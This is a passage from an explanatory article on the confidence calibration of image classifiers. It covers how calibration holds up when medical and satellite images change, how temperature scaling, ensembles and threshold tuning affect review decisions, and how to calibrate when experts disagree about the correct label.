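|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, collapsed lung | 2.2% | 2.8% | 83% | 86% |
| ResNet, fluid | 18.1% | 18.1% | 72% | 76% |
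| DenseNet, collapsed lung | 4.9% | 4.6% | 79% | 82% |
| DenseNet, fluid | 10.0% | 10.5% | 70% | 74% |

Temperature scaling didn't improve ECE, and the Brier score got slightly worse in three cases and stayed the same in the fourth. These results are better evidence against it than the finding Zhang and colleagues emphasize, that confidence in wrong answers rose in all four cases. That rise was inevitable, because a temperature below 1 raises the confidence of every prediction, right or wrong. The temperatures are also unreliable, since the researchers had only 202 CheXpert images to fit them on. A hospital that followed the standard advice with a validation set of this size would have gained nothing at the new site and made the errors there harder to notice.

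### Four kinds of medical image

Hekler and colleagues also checked whether their ImageNet results hold for medical images. They fine-tuned ImageNet-pretrained ResNet, ViT, ConvNeXt and BEiT networks on four datasets: breast ultrasounds, photographs of skin lesions, retinal scans, and chest X-rays of children.

The ImageNet results didn't carry over. On all four collections, the two convolutional designs, ResNet and ConvNeXt, were more accurate and better calibrated than the two transformers. On ImageNet, ConvNeXt had been more accurate than ViT but much worse calibrated. Comparing these two designs therefore suggests that accuracy and calibration conflict on ImageNet but go together on medical images. With only four networks, we can't tell whether accuracy had anything to do with the better calibration or whether convolutions simply suit medical images, as Hekler and colleagues suggest.

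Recalibration worked about as well on skin lesions as on ordinary photographs, but less well on the other three collections. Simple temperature-based methods were the most reliable there, whereas more flexible corrections had worked better on ImageNet. The size of the collections may be part of the reason. The breast collection has only 780 images, so very few were left for fitting a correction, and fitting a flexible correction takes more images than fitting a single number.

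The researchers then damaged the skin images in 15 ways, including some typical of clinical images, such as black corners or characters on the picture. This time ECE rose along with classification error for every design, including ConvNeXt and BEiT. Hekler and colleagues conclude that the recent networks' earlier apparent immunity came from how they were trained, in particular from pre-training on huge numbers of similar images, and not from their design.

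A plainer explanation is also possible. If fine-tuning on medical images removed the initial underconfidence, there was nothing left for the shift to cancel. Either way, a hospital can't assume that a network which stays calibrated on foggy photographs of dogs will do so on badly lit photographs of skin. (ConvNeXt did at least have the lowest ECE on the damaged skin images, and the highest accuracy.)

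### What helped in 420 trained classifiers

Real shifts can behave differently from simulated damage. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues studied eight tasks with real shifts. They tested classifiers on mammograms from unfamiliar scanners, tissue samples from hospitals with different staining, retinal photographs from other countries, wild animals in new places, and sketches instead of photographs. They trained 240 classifiers from scratch and made another 180 by fine-tuning foundation models, which are large networks that other developers had pre-trained on very large datasets. They combined five ways of training with ten ways of correcting confidence afterwards.

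The most effective correction for a single network was fitted on clean images plus photographs of textures, such as fabric or bark. Because the textures had nothing to do with the task, the researchers gave each one a target that spread the probability equally over all labels. They found that about one texture for every ten ordinary images worked well. On all eight tasks, corrections fitted this way gave the best calibration under shift. Temperature scaling with textures did at least as well as a more elaborate method designed for shifted images, and when both methods were fitted with textures, their results did not differ significantly.

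Pictures of fabric can help with mammograms because they make the network less confident about every image. Temperature scaling still fits only one number, so the textures can change only the temperature, and they raise it because their targets reward low confidence. Lower confidence is useful if a shift is coming, but it also explains why, on several of the study's tasks, the corrections with the lowest ECE under shift had a clearly higher ECE on ordinary images.

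Changes to training had a similar effect. Without recalibration, combining label smoothing with entropy regularization, which penalizes predictions that concentrate on one label, gave the best results under shift. This combination had the lowest ECE on seven of the eight tasks and halved the ECE of ordinary training on two of them. Neither technique did as well alone. After recalibration, however, no training method consistently beat the ordinary loss, so a developer who plans to recalibrate has little reason to change the loss to improve calibration.

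Roschewitz and colleagues found that fine-tuned foundation models were better calibrated under shift than networks trained from scratch, whichever correction they applied. The fine-tuned models were also more accurate, so calibration and accuracy improved together in this case. Recalibrating these models through temperature scaling with textures still helped, and on six of the eight tasks it gave the best average calibration across ordinary and shifted images.

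Ensembles of only three networks improved calibration further, on ordinary and shifted images alike, and ensembles of fine-tuned foundation models were the best calibrated of all. Two details matter in practice:

- Fitting a temperature to each network *before* averaging gave a lower ECE under shift than fitting one to the averaged predictions. On five of the tasks, the order that was better under shift was worse on ordinary images.
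- Textures, which had helped single networks, often made ensembles worse. Averaging networks that disagree already lowers confidence, so the textures probably push it too low.

Nearly every method in this study that helped under shift seems to have done so by lowering confidence. The right amount to lower it depends on how severe the shift is, which nobody knows in advance.

### Satellite images under cloud

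In *Beyond Accuracy: Assessing Calibration of Geospatial Foundation Models* (August 2026), Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues directly tested whether results on clean images predict which networks will stay calibrated when the images change. (Hesse and colleagues' study of 326 classifiers has the same main title but is unrelated.) Lehmann's team compared 16 encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of numbers for a smaller classifier to use. Eight had learned from satellite or aerial images, seven had learned from ordinary photographs, and one was an untrained baseline. The team left the encoders unchanged, trained the same simple last layer on each, and averaged the results over four collections of satellite and aerial images. They then added simulated cloud, sensor noise or motion blur at five severities.

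| Images | Accuracy, all 16 | ECE, satellite encoders | ECE, general encoders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 84% | 3.4% | 3.8% |
| Motion blur, severity 3 | 66% | 17% | 7% |
| Cloud, severity 3 | 34% | 40% | 24% |
| Sensor noise, severity 3 | 15% | 69% | 43% |

On clean images, the satellite and general encoders were indistinguishable in both accuracy and calibration. When the images were damaged, the satellite encoders had the higher average ECE in all 15 combinations of damage type and severity. Their accuracy was only slightly lower than that of the general encoders, so the difference in ECE comes mainly from their confidence. One satellite encoder, TerraMind, reached an ECE of 90% under the heaviest noise. For an overconfident classifier, this requires an average confidence of at least 90% while nearly all its labels are wrong.

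Lehmann and colleagues found that the satellite encoders' internal representations changed less than the general encoders' when the images were damaged. On a scale where 1 means an unchanged arrangement, the satellite encoders averaged about 0.82 and the general encoders 0.61. If the representation barely changes, the last layer gets nearly the same input, so its confidence barely falls. This resembles the earlier finding about the length of *h*, but it doesn't prove that rigid representations cause confident errors. Panopticon's representation was also rigid, yet it made the fewest confident errors of the satellite encoders. The general encoders may also have benefited from training on blurred and recoloured images, and the two groups differ in design and size.

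The encoders' order also changed. The Kendall correlation between their rankings by ECE on clean images and at cloud severity 3 was only 0.07. It was 0.27 when the clean-image ranking used accuracy instead of ECE.

Part of this is probably noise in the clean ranking. Fourteen of the 16 encoders had clean ECEs between 2% and 5%, and three of the four test sets have only about 1,000 images, so chance could easily reorder encoders this close together. But a larger test set would not have made the clean ranking a good predictor of calibration under cloud, because ECE also doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. Swin-Tiny and Prithvi had the highest clean ECEs, at 6.4% and 6.2%. At cloud severity 3, Swin-Tiny was the best calibrated of the 16, with an ECE of 9%, and Prithvi was among the worst, with 59%.

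The effects of temperature scaling suggest why. Fitted on 400 clean images per collection, temperature scaling raised Swin-Tiny's ECE under this cloud by 6.9 points and lowered Prithvi's by 6.6, as we would expect if Swin-Tiny was underconfident beforehand and Prithvi overconfident. Across all 16 encoders, it raised ECE for ten and lowered it for six, and the satellite encoders' average ECE rose from 40.0% to 40.3%.

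Ensembles also helped little, lowering ECE by an average of just 2.4 points at the same severity. However, their five members shared one encoder and differed only in the last layer. Ovadia and colleagues had averaged whole networks, and had found that methods that vary only the last layer did little under shift. If the encoder gives all five members the same misleading numbers, their predictions will differ little. A third method replaced the last layer with a Gaussian process, a model that also estimates how uncertain its own fit is. This roughly halved ECE under severe cloud but tripled it on clean images.

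These conditions are extreme. Few people would use a classifier that is right 34% of the time, and an operator could screen out images that are mostly cloud. The milder results are more relevant to practice. Motion blur left accuracy at 66% but still raised the satellite encoders' ECE to five times its value on clean images. The study did not fine-tune any encoders, and doing so might change these results.

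Users of foundation models for satellite images currently have almost no information about how well calibrated these models are. Lehmann and colleagues searched 152 papers that present such models, and none reported a calibration metric, even for clean images. When the papers mention calibration, they nearly always mean adjusting the sensor.

### Is one fitted number enough?

The best reply to the view that accurate networks are worse calibrated was that temperature scaling removes most of the difference. That reply still holds for images like those used to fit the temperature. On other images, a temperature fitted to clean data may remove part of the calibration error, leave it unchanged or increase it, depending largely on whether the network was overconfident or underconfident before scaling. A developer can check for this risk before deployment, without any shifted images, by looking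 at the fitted temperature. A temperature below 1 raises the network's confidence, which is risky wherever the images may get worse.

The obvious remedy is to refit the temperature on the new images. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) notes that nobody can choose a suitable temperature for a shifted dataset without labelled images from it. A hospital with a new scanner can get these by having its physicians label some of the first scans. If the new scanner then stays the same, a single temperature may well be enough again, but somebody has to notice the change, label the scans and refit the temperature.

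Calibrating a self-driving car's classifier is harder, because the weather changes from hour to hour. The confidence of the imaginary network in the earlier table should be nine points higher on clean images and three points lower on badly damaged ones, and no single temperature can make both corrections. Some researchers therefore let the temperature vary from image to image. *Quantile Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration* (2026) sets it according to how an image's confidence ranks among those of other images, and reports lower calibration error at increasing severities of shift. The method relies on the shift roughly preserving the order of the confidences. Roschewitz and colleagues tested an older method of this kind, which uses the distance between a new image and familiar ones. It helped a lot with mammograms, did little on many tasks, and made some results worse.

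### Is clean accuracy a guide to calibration in use?

Minderer and colleagues thought it reasonable to hope that good calibration on ordinary images would generally carry over to unexpected shifts, because it mostly had across their 180 networks. Ovadia and colleagues had concluded that better accuracy and calibration on ordinary images usually don't carry over, and the satellite results match that conclusion.

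Some of this disagreement comes from which models were tested. The 2021 networks ranged from AlexNet to the best of their day, and a network that is far better on clean photographs is usually better on damaged ones too. The satellite encoders were all about equally good on clean images. Someone choosing between leading models usually faces similarly small differences, and a lead of one or two points in clean accuracy is very weak evidence about calibration after a shift.

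Accuracy on the *shifted* images is a better guide to calibration. Under most kinds of image damage, the satellite encoders that stayed more accurate also stayed better calibrated. The agreement between the two rankings was about 0.4 to 0.6, though it disappeared under the heaviest noise. Some of this agreement arises because ECE is calculated partly from accuracy. The agreement still means that work on keeping networks accurate under shift should usually help their calibration too. But accuracy is of little use as a substitute for measuring calibration, because anyone with enough labelled images to measure accuracy after a shift can measure calibration on the same images.

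## Whether calibration changes decisions once accuracy is known

Measuring calibration is useful only if the result could change what someone does with the classifier. A hospital that knows one network classifies 90% of its images correctly and another 85% may already know which to buy. Whether it also needs to know their calibration depends on how it will use their confidence scores. The simplest use to analyse is selective prediction, in which the hospital accepts a label if its confidence is above a threshold and has a person review the other images.

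### When to ask a person

Suppose that a wrong label costs *L*, a review costs *r*, and the reviewer always finds the correct label. If the classifier's label is right with probability *p*, accepting it costs $(1-p)L$ on average. Review is therefore cheaper when

$$(1-p)\,L > r, \quad\text{or equivalently}\quad p < 1-\frac{r}{L}$$

With an error cost of 20 and a review cost of 1, the hospital should review every image whose label has less than a 95% chance of being right. (Reviewers who make mistakes lower the threshold. If they are wrong 2% of the time, a review really costs 1.4, and the threshold falls to 93%.)

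The rule needs *p*, but the classifier supplies only its confidence. Cattelan and Silva (2023), in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, cite a result from 1970 that ordinary softmax confidence is the best score for this purpose if the softmax outputs are the true probabilities. If they aren't, two classifiers with the same accuracy can cost very different amounts. The three classifiers below are all right on 85% of images:

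| Confidence | Images reviewed | Average cost per image |
|---|---|---|
| 0.97 on every image | none | 0.15 × 20 = 3 |
| 0.85 on every image | all | 1 |
| 0.99 on half the images, 0.71 on the other half, both correct | half | 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.6 |

The first classifier is overconfident, so the hospital reviews nothing and pays for every error. The second is calibrated, and the hospital saves 2 per image, but only by sending every image to reviewers, as it would without a classifier. The third is also calibrated, and its confidence separates easy images from hard ones, which saves another 0.4 per image.

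### Which errors in confidence are expensive

Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025), in *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*, derived the cost of miscalibration for any choice between two actions. Let *t* be the correct threshold, here 0.95, and let $a(c)$ be the classifier's accuracy on images with confidence *c*. With the costs above, their formula becomes

$$\text{extra cost} = L\,\lvert a(c)-t\rvert$$

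if *c* and $a(c)$ are on opposite sides of the threshold, and zero otherwise. Miscalibration costs nothing unless it changes the decision:

| Confidence | Accuracy | Calibration error | What the hospital does | Extra cost per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 85% | 12 points | accepts, should review | 2.0 |
| 0.96 | 94% | 2 points | accepts, should review | 0.2 |
| 0.80 | 60% | 20 points | reviews, rightly | 0 |
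| 0.90 | 99% | 9 points | reviews, should accept | 0.8 |

The largest calibration error in the table is harmless, because the hospital would review those images anyway. ECE counts every gap equally, wherever it falls, so it is a rather crude guide to how much miscalibration will harm a particular user.

With these costs, overconfidence can do more harm than underconfidence. At worst, an overconfident classifier leads the hospital to accept a label that is certainly wrong, which costs 20 when a review would have cost 1, so overconfidence adds at most 19 per image. Underconfidence adds at most 1, the cost of an unnecessary review. The asymmetry reverses if "review" means an invasive test that costs 15. The threshold then falls to 25%, and underconfidence can add up to 15 per image, while overconfidence can add only 5.

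Even when a single review takes little time, a large number of them may take more time than radiologists have. Suppose a hospital takes 1,000 scans a day and its radiologists have time to review 200. An underconfident network that flags all 1,000 forces them to hurry or to leave patients waiting, and the cost of each review rises above 1. They might also start ignoring the flags, which would remove the protection for the images that need a second look.

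Some current networks are underconfident enough for this to happen. In *When Models Know When They Do Not Know*, Hao, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured an ECE of 26% for EVA02-Large, one of the most accurate ImageNet classifiers. It gets only about 10% of the images wrong, so overconfidence can't account for an ECE that large. If it is underconfident throughout, its average confidence is about 64%, so at least a third of its images must fall below a 95% confidence threshold. Temperature scaling reduced the ECE to 3%.

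### The case for choosing by accuracy

Minderer and colleagues used a simulation to test whether a user should prefer the more accurate or the better calibrated of two networks. The simulation assigned one penalty to each wrong label and another to each image that the classifier left to a person. They varied the ratio of the two penalties and the share of images left to a person, called the abstention rate.

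The main comparison was between two BiT networks. The larger had a classification error 8 percentage points lower, and the smaller had an ECE 0.9 points lower. At every abstention rate up to 70%, and at every cost ratio tested, the larger and more accurate network cost less. Results for other pairs were similar:

- Between two ViTs, a lead of 7.6 points in accuracy outweighed a deficit of 0.7 points in ECE at every setting.
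- BiTs with longer pre-training cost less than those with shorter pre-training, despite their slightly higher ECE.
- The ResNeXt-WSL network that beat a small ViT by 3 points in accuracy, but had an ECE 3 points higher, cost less in most practical settings.

Calibration outweighed accuracy only in a few cases, at very high abstention rates. Minderer and colleagues conclude that in this scenario, a user choosing among networks in the same family should always take the most accurate one. They add that the consequences of real decisions are more complex and might change this conclusion.

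The formula of Perez-Lebel and colleagues helps explain why small differences in ECE matter so little. Miscalibration adds cost only when the threshold lies between confidence and accuracy, so in those cases accuracy can't be further from the threshold than the calibration error. The average extra cost is therefore at most *L* times the exact ECE. With an error cost of 20, that is at most 0.20 and 0.34 per image for the ViTs, whose ECEs were 1.0% and 1.7%. The lead in accuracy is worth about 1.5 per image if nobody reviews anything, though less if reviewers catch many of the errors.

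The same calculation is much less reassuring for badly miscalibrated networks. An overconfident network with an ECE of 16.5%, like the 110-layer ResNet of 2017, could incur an extra loss of up to 3.3 per image.

The simulation is also weaker evidence than it looks, because it tests only accuracy and the order in which confidence ranks the images. Minderer and colleagues state that the cost depends on both accuracy and calibration, but they set the abstention rate directly. At a rate of 30%, a person handles the 30% of images with the lowest confidence, however high that confidence is. If a network's confidence were ten points too high on every image, the same images would go to a person and the cost would be the same. The simulation therefore couldn't have detected the loss of 2 per image in the first example, which arose because the hospital trusted the number 0.97.

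That makes the result most relevant to a hospital with a fixed reviewing capacity. If its radiologists can review 200 scans a day, they should review the 200 on which the classifier is least confident, and it matters little whether its confidence on the rest is 0.9 or 0.99.

### Tuning the threshold instead

A hospital without a fixed capacity can also avoid relying on the stated confidence by collecting its own labelled images and choosing the threshold that would have cost least on them. In the first example, it would find that accepting every label costs 3 per image and reviewing them all costs 1, so it would set the threshold above 0.97.

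Perez-Lebel and colleagues proved that moving the threshold can work as well as recalibration. Suppose a network is right on 85% of the images it labels with 0.97 confidence, 95% of those at 0.99, and 99% of those at 0.999. The hospital could correct these confidences and keep its threshold of 0.95, or leave them unchanged and raise the threshold to 0.99. Either way, it would accept the same labels. The proof requires that accuracy never falls as confidence rises. If the network were right on only 90% of the images at 0.999, no single threshold would accept the labels at 0.99 and reject the rest, but recalibration would still lead to the right decisions.

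The two methods need much the same data, because both require the hospital to measure how accurate the network is at different levels of confidence. The alternative to measuring calibration therefore involves a similar measurement.

Neither method helps with images that have the same confidence but different chances of being right. Perez-Lebel and colleagues call the resulting loss the grouping regret. Suppose the network that always gives a confidence of 0.97 is in fact right on 99% of sharp scans and 71% of blurred ones, in equal numbers. Its total avoidable cost of 2.4 per image then has two parts:

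$$\underbrace{3-1}_{\text{miscalibration}} + \underbrace{1-0.6}_{\text{grouping}} = 2.4$$

Recalibration or a new threshold removes the first part. Removing the second part requires information that the confidence doesn't contain, such as whether the scan is blurred. Their experiments on text classifiers used estimates of the two parts to predict when further training would help more than recalibration alone.

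### Ranking right answers above wrong ones

If the user tunes the threshold, the quality of decisions depends on accuracy and on how well confidence ranks correct predictions above wrong ones. The usual measure of this ranking is the AUROC of confidence, the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 1 if every correct prediction has higher confidence than every wrong one, and 0.5 if confidence carries no information about which predictions are correct.

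Galil and colleagues use two imaginary models to show how far calibration can differ from the ability to separate right predictions from wrong ones. Both models predict whether a share price will rise, fall or stay the same. Model A gives every prediction the same confidence. Model B is right much less often, but its confidence is always 0.6 when it is right and 0.4 when it is wrong.

| | Model A | Model B |
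|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 95% | 40% |
| Confidence | always 0.95 | 0.6 if right, 0.4 if wrong |
| ECE | 0 | 0.4 |
| NLL | 0.23 | 0.93 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |

An investor who acts only on Model B's predictions at 0.6 never loses money, while every investment based on Model A has a 5% chance of failing. Model A nevertheless scores better on accuracy, ECE, NLL and the Brier score. Model B's miscalibration is also easy to fix by replacing 0.6 with 1 and 0.4 with 0, whereas no correction to Model A's confidence would help the investor choose between its predictions.

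Whether Model B's high AUROC makes up for its lower accuracy depends on how much an error costs relative to a review. If an error costs 20 and a review costs 1, Model A costs 1 per case whether the user accepts its answers or reviews them, while Model B costs 0.6 because only 60% of its cases need review. If an error costs 10 instead, accepting all of Model A's answers costs 0.5 per case, which makes Model A cheaper.

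### Accurate networks with poor ranking

Real networks differ less than this, but enough to matter. Across the 523 ImageNet classifiers that Galil and colleagues tested, AUROC ranged from 0.77 to 0.88, and its rank correlation with accuracy was only 0.03. Calibration did not reliably predict AUROC either. As DLA networks became larger and more accurate, their ECE got worse but their AUROC improved. The opposite happened in the XCiT family without distillation.

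Galil and colleagues also measured coverage, the share of images on which a classifier gives an answer. One ViT was right on 99% of its answers at a coverage of 47%, and on 95% at a coverage of 80%. EfficientNet-V2-XL, a convolutional network, could not reach either level of accuracy at any coverage. The ViT with the highest AUROC was also the fourth most accurate of the 523 classifiers, so better ranking did not require giving up accuracy. A smaller network, ViT-B/32-SAM, is a better example of a conflict between ranking and accuracy. It was less accurate overall than EfficientNet-V2-XL, but was right more than 95% of the time at every coverage below 50%.

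Cattelan and Silva compared these networks at the coverage where 2% of the answers are wrong. Their figures give the following costs if an error costs 20 and a review 1:

| Network | Coverage at 2% error | Average cost per image |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/16-384 (highest AUROC) | 61.9% | 0.63 |
| ViT-B/32-SAM | 36.2% | 0.78 |
| EfficientNet-V2-XL | cannot reach 2% | at least 1 |
| EfficientNet-V2-XL with a repaired score | 55.3% | 0.67 |

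At least 5% of EfficientNet-V2-XL's accepted labels are wrong, whatever confidence threshold the user sets. At these costs, accepting labels with a 5% error rate is no cheaper than reviewing the images. So a hospital would save nothing by using this very accurate network with its ordinary confidence scores, and would do better with the less accurate ViT-B/32-SAM.

The last row of the table changes the argument, however. Cattelan and Silva repaired the ranking without retraining the network. They subtracted the average logit from all of an image's logits, divided the results by a measure of their overall size, and used the largest of the resulting numbers as the confidence score:

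$$z' = \frac{z-\mu(z)}{\lVert z-\mu(z)\rVert_p}, \qquad \lVert v\rVert_p = \Big(\sum_k \lvert v_k\rvert^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

Here $\mu(z)$ is the average logit, and *p* is a number that the user tunes on labelled images. This and other scores were tested on 84 ImageNet classifiers. Once each classifier had a suitable score, its accuracy almost completely determined how well it did at selective prediction. The benefits persisted when the images changed. This is the best evidence for the sceptical view that a user who can repair the ranking and tune the threshold should usually choose the most accurate network.

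A user still needs labelled images to find which repaired score corresponds to a 5% risk of error, because the score is not a probability that they can compare with 0.95.

Temperature scaling can also change the ranking of images by confidence, even though it never changes a predicted label. Suppose one image has logits of 2, 1 and −5 and another has logits of 2, 0.3 and 0.3. At a temperature of 0.5, the second image has the higher confidence, 0.94 against 0.88. At a temperature of 2, the first has the higher confidence, 0.61 against 0.54. Galil and colleagues found that temperature scaling usually improved AUROC but tended to lower it for networks with a fitted temperature above 1. These networks are generally overconfident, so correcting their confidence may slightly harm their ranking.

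### Uses that need the number itself

The sceptical view depends on having labelled images from the place of use and one fixed pair of costs. Often a user has neither.

The harm from an error varies from one image to the next. Suppose missing one disease is 20 times as bad as having to review an image, and missing another is 100 times as bad. With calibrated confidence, a hospital can calculate that it should review images below 95% confidence for the first disease and below 99% for the second, and it can recalculate these thresholds when the harms change. If confidence is not calibrated, the hospital has to tune a separate threshold for each level of harm, and doing this for many levels more or less measures the network's calibration.

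Calibration also matters when a system combines a classifier's output with other evidence. Suppose a car's camera network, trained on equal numbers of clear and obstructed roads, gives a 90% probability that an obstruction is ahead, or odds of 9 to 1. The radar then gives a reading that is 30 times as likely on a clear road as on an obstructed one. If the two sensors err independently, the odds fall to 9 to 30, a probability of about 23%. If the network had been overconfident and given 99%, the same calculation would have produced 77%, and the car might have braked unnecessarily. Ranking images correctly would not prevent this error, because the calculation uses the size of the probability. With enough recordings from both sensors, engineers could instead train a combined system, which could learn to discount the camera network's overconfidence.

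Comparing two classifiers' confidence on the same image raises a similar problem. Hao and colleagues used the difference in confidence to decide when a small network was good enough and when to run a larger one. Their results support the argument in principle, since calibrating both models first consistently improved the choice for language models. On ImageNet, it made almost no difference because the small network was already well calibrated.

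When a system moves to a new hospital, calibration helps most if the images look the same but the disease is more or less common. The new hospital can then correct the probabilities by adjusting the odds, as in the earlier example of a network trained on equal numbers of scans with and without a disease. It needs no labelled scans for this if it knows how common the disease is at both hospitals, but it could not make the correction with a score that only ranks patients. If the images change, calibration often fails, just as a tuned threshold does, which weakens the argument that calibration is useful for moving systems between hospitals.

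In some tasks, the classifier can't leave any cases to a person. Galil and colleagues cite weather forecasting, which requires a probability every day. They recommend ECE or the Brier score for such tasks, since AUROC and coverage would be meaningless.

These arguments rest on arithmetic and benchmarks, not on records of what happened to patients or drivers. Minderer and colleagues simulated the losses in their study, and the experiments by Perez-Lebel and colleagues use text. Medical researchers have a suitable measure, called net benefit, which weighs the value of correctly treating sick patients against the harm of treating healthy ones. Perez-Lebel and colleagues cite a 2015 study of how miscalibration affects net benefit, but that study was also a simulation. The arithmetic shows that miscalibration can cause large losses, but not how often it changes a real doctor's decision, which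 depends partly on how much doctors rely on the classifier's confidence.

### When experts disagree about the label

So far, every image has had one correct label. In practice, researchers often ask several people and keep the majority's answer. Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, show that this can hide overconfidence. (This is a different paper from the 2024 study of small networks by Tao, Zhu and colleagues.)

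Suppose seven out of ten dermatologists call each mole in a group benign and three call it malignant, so the majority label is always "benign". A network that answers "benign" with a confidence of 0.99 looks accurate and well calibrated because it agrees with the majority labels. But a randomly chosen dermatologist would disagree with it 30% of the time. Under the rule with a threshold of 95%, the hospital would accept all the network's answers without review, even though these are the cases where a second opinion is most likely to differ.

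Temperature scaling fitted to majority labels doesn't correct this, because the loss rewards confidence close to 1 on every such image. In a small artificial example, it cut the ECE against majority labels from 3.3% to 1.1% but raised the ECE against the full spread of labels from 6.3% to 9.6%. Tao and colleagues therefore fitted the temperature to the full spread, so that a 7–3 split counts as a target of 0.7 and 0.3. They measured ECE against labels drawn at random from those that people gave:

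| Images and network | Temperature fitted to majority labels | Temperature fitted to all labels |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 4.3% | 1.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ViT | 4.5% | 0.9% |
| Skin lesions (ISIC 2019), EfficientNet-B4 | 18.7% | 9.8% |
| Skin lesions (DermaMNIST), ResNet-18 | 22.3% | 5.1% |

The CIFAR-10 labels came from about 51 people per image. For the skin lesions, the researchers had to simulate the dermatologists, using typical rates at which experts confuse one condition with another. Those rates depended only on the condition, so a clear melanoma had the same simulated disagreement as a doubtful one. The CIFAR-10 results are therefore more trustworthy, though less relevant to medicine.

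Greater accuracy doesn't solve this problem. On CIFAR-10, the ViT matched 98.1% of the majority labels and the ResNet 97.3%, yet the ViT's ECE was no lower than the ResNet's when the temperatures were fitted to majority labels. A network that matched every majority label with a confidence of 1 would have perfect accuracy and an ordinary ECE of zero, but it would still be overconfident by the average share of people who disagree with the majority.

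The remedy may need only one label per image, from a randomly chosen person. Tao and colleagues found that this worked nearly as well as the full spread of labels in all eight combinations of data and network they tested, two of which used text. Individual labels vary, but over thousands of images they occur in the right proportions. A hospital that already stores each expert's answer could fit the temperature to one randomly chosen answer per image instead of the majority answer.

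Whether a hospital should calibrate a classifier to the spread of expert opinion depends on which errors it wants to avoid. Tao and colleagues treat disagreement as uncertainty inherent in the task, which seems right for a blurred picture that could be a cat or a dog. But a biopsy can often settle whether a mole is cancerous. If biopsies showed that the majority was right about 90% of the moles on which experts split 7–3, a confidence of 0.7 would match the experts' opinions but would be 20 percentage points too low as a prediction of the biopsy result. A hospital that wants to avoid missed cancers should calibrate against biopsies where it has them, and use the spread of opinions where it doesn't.
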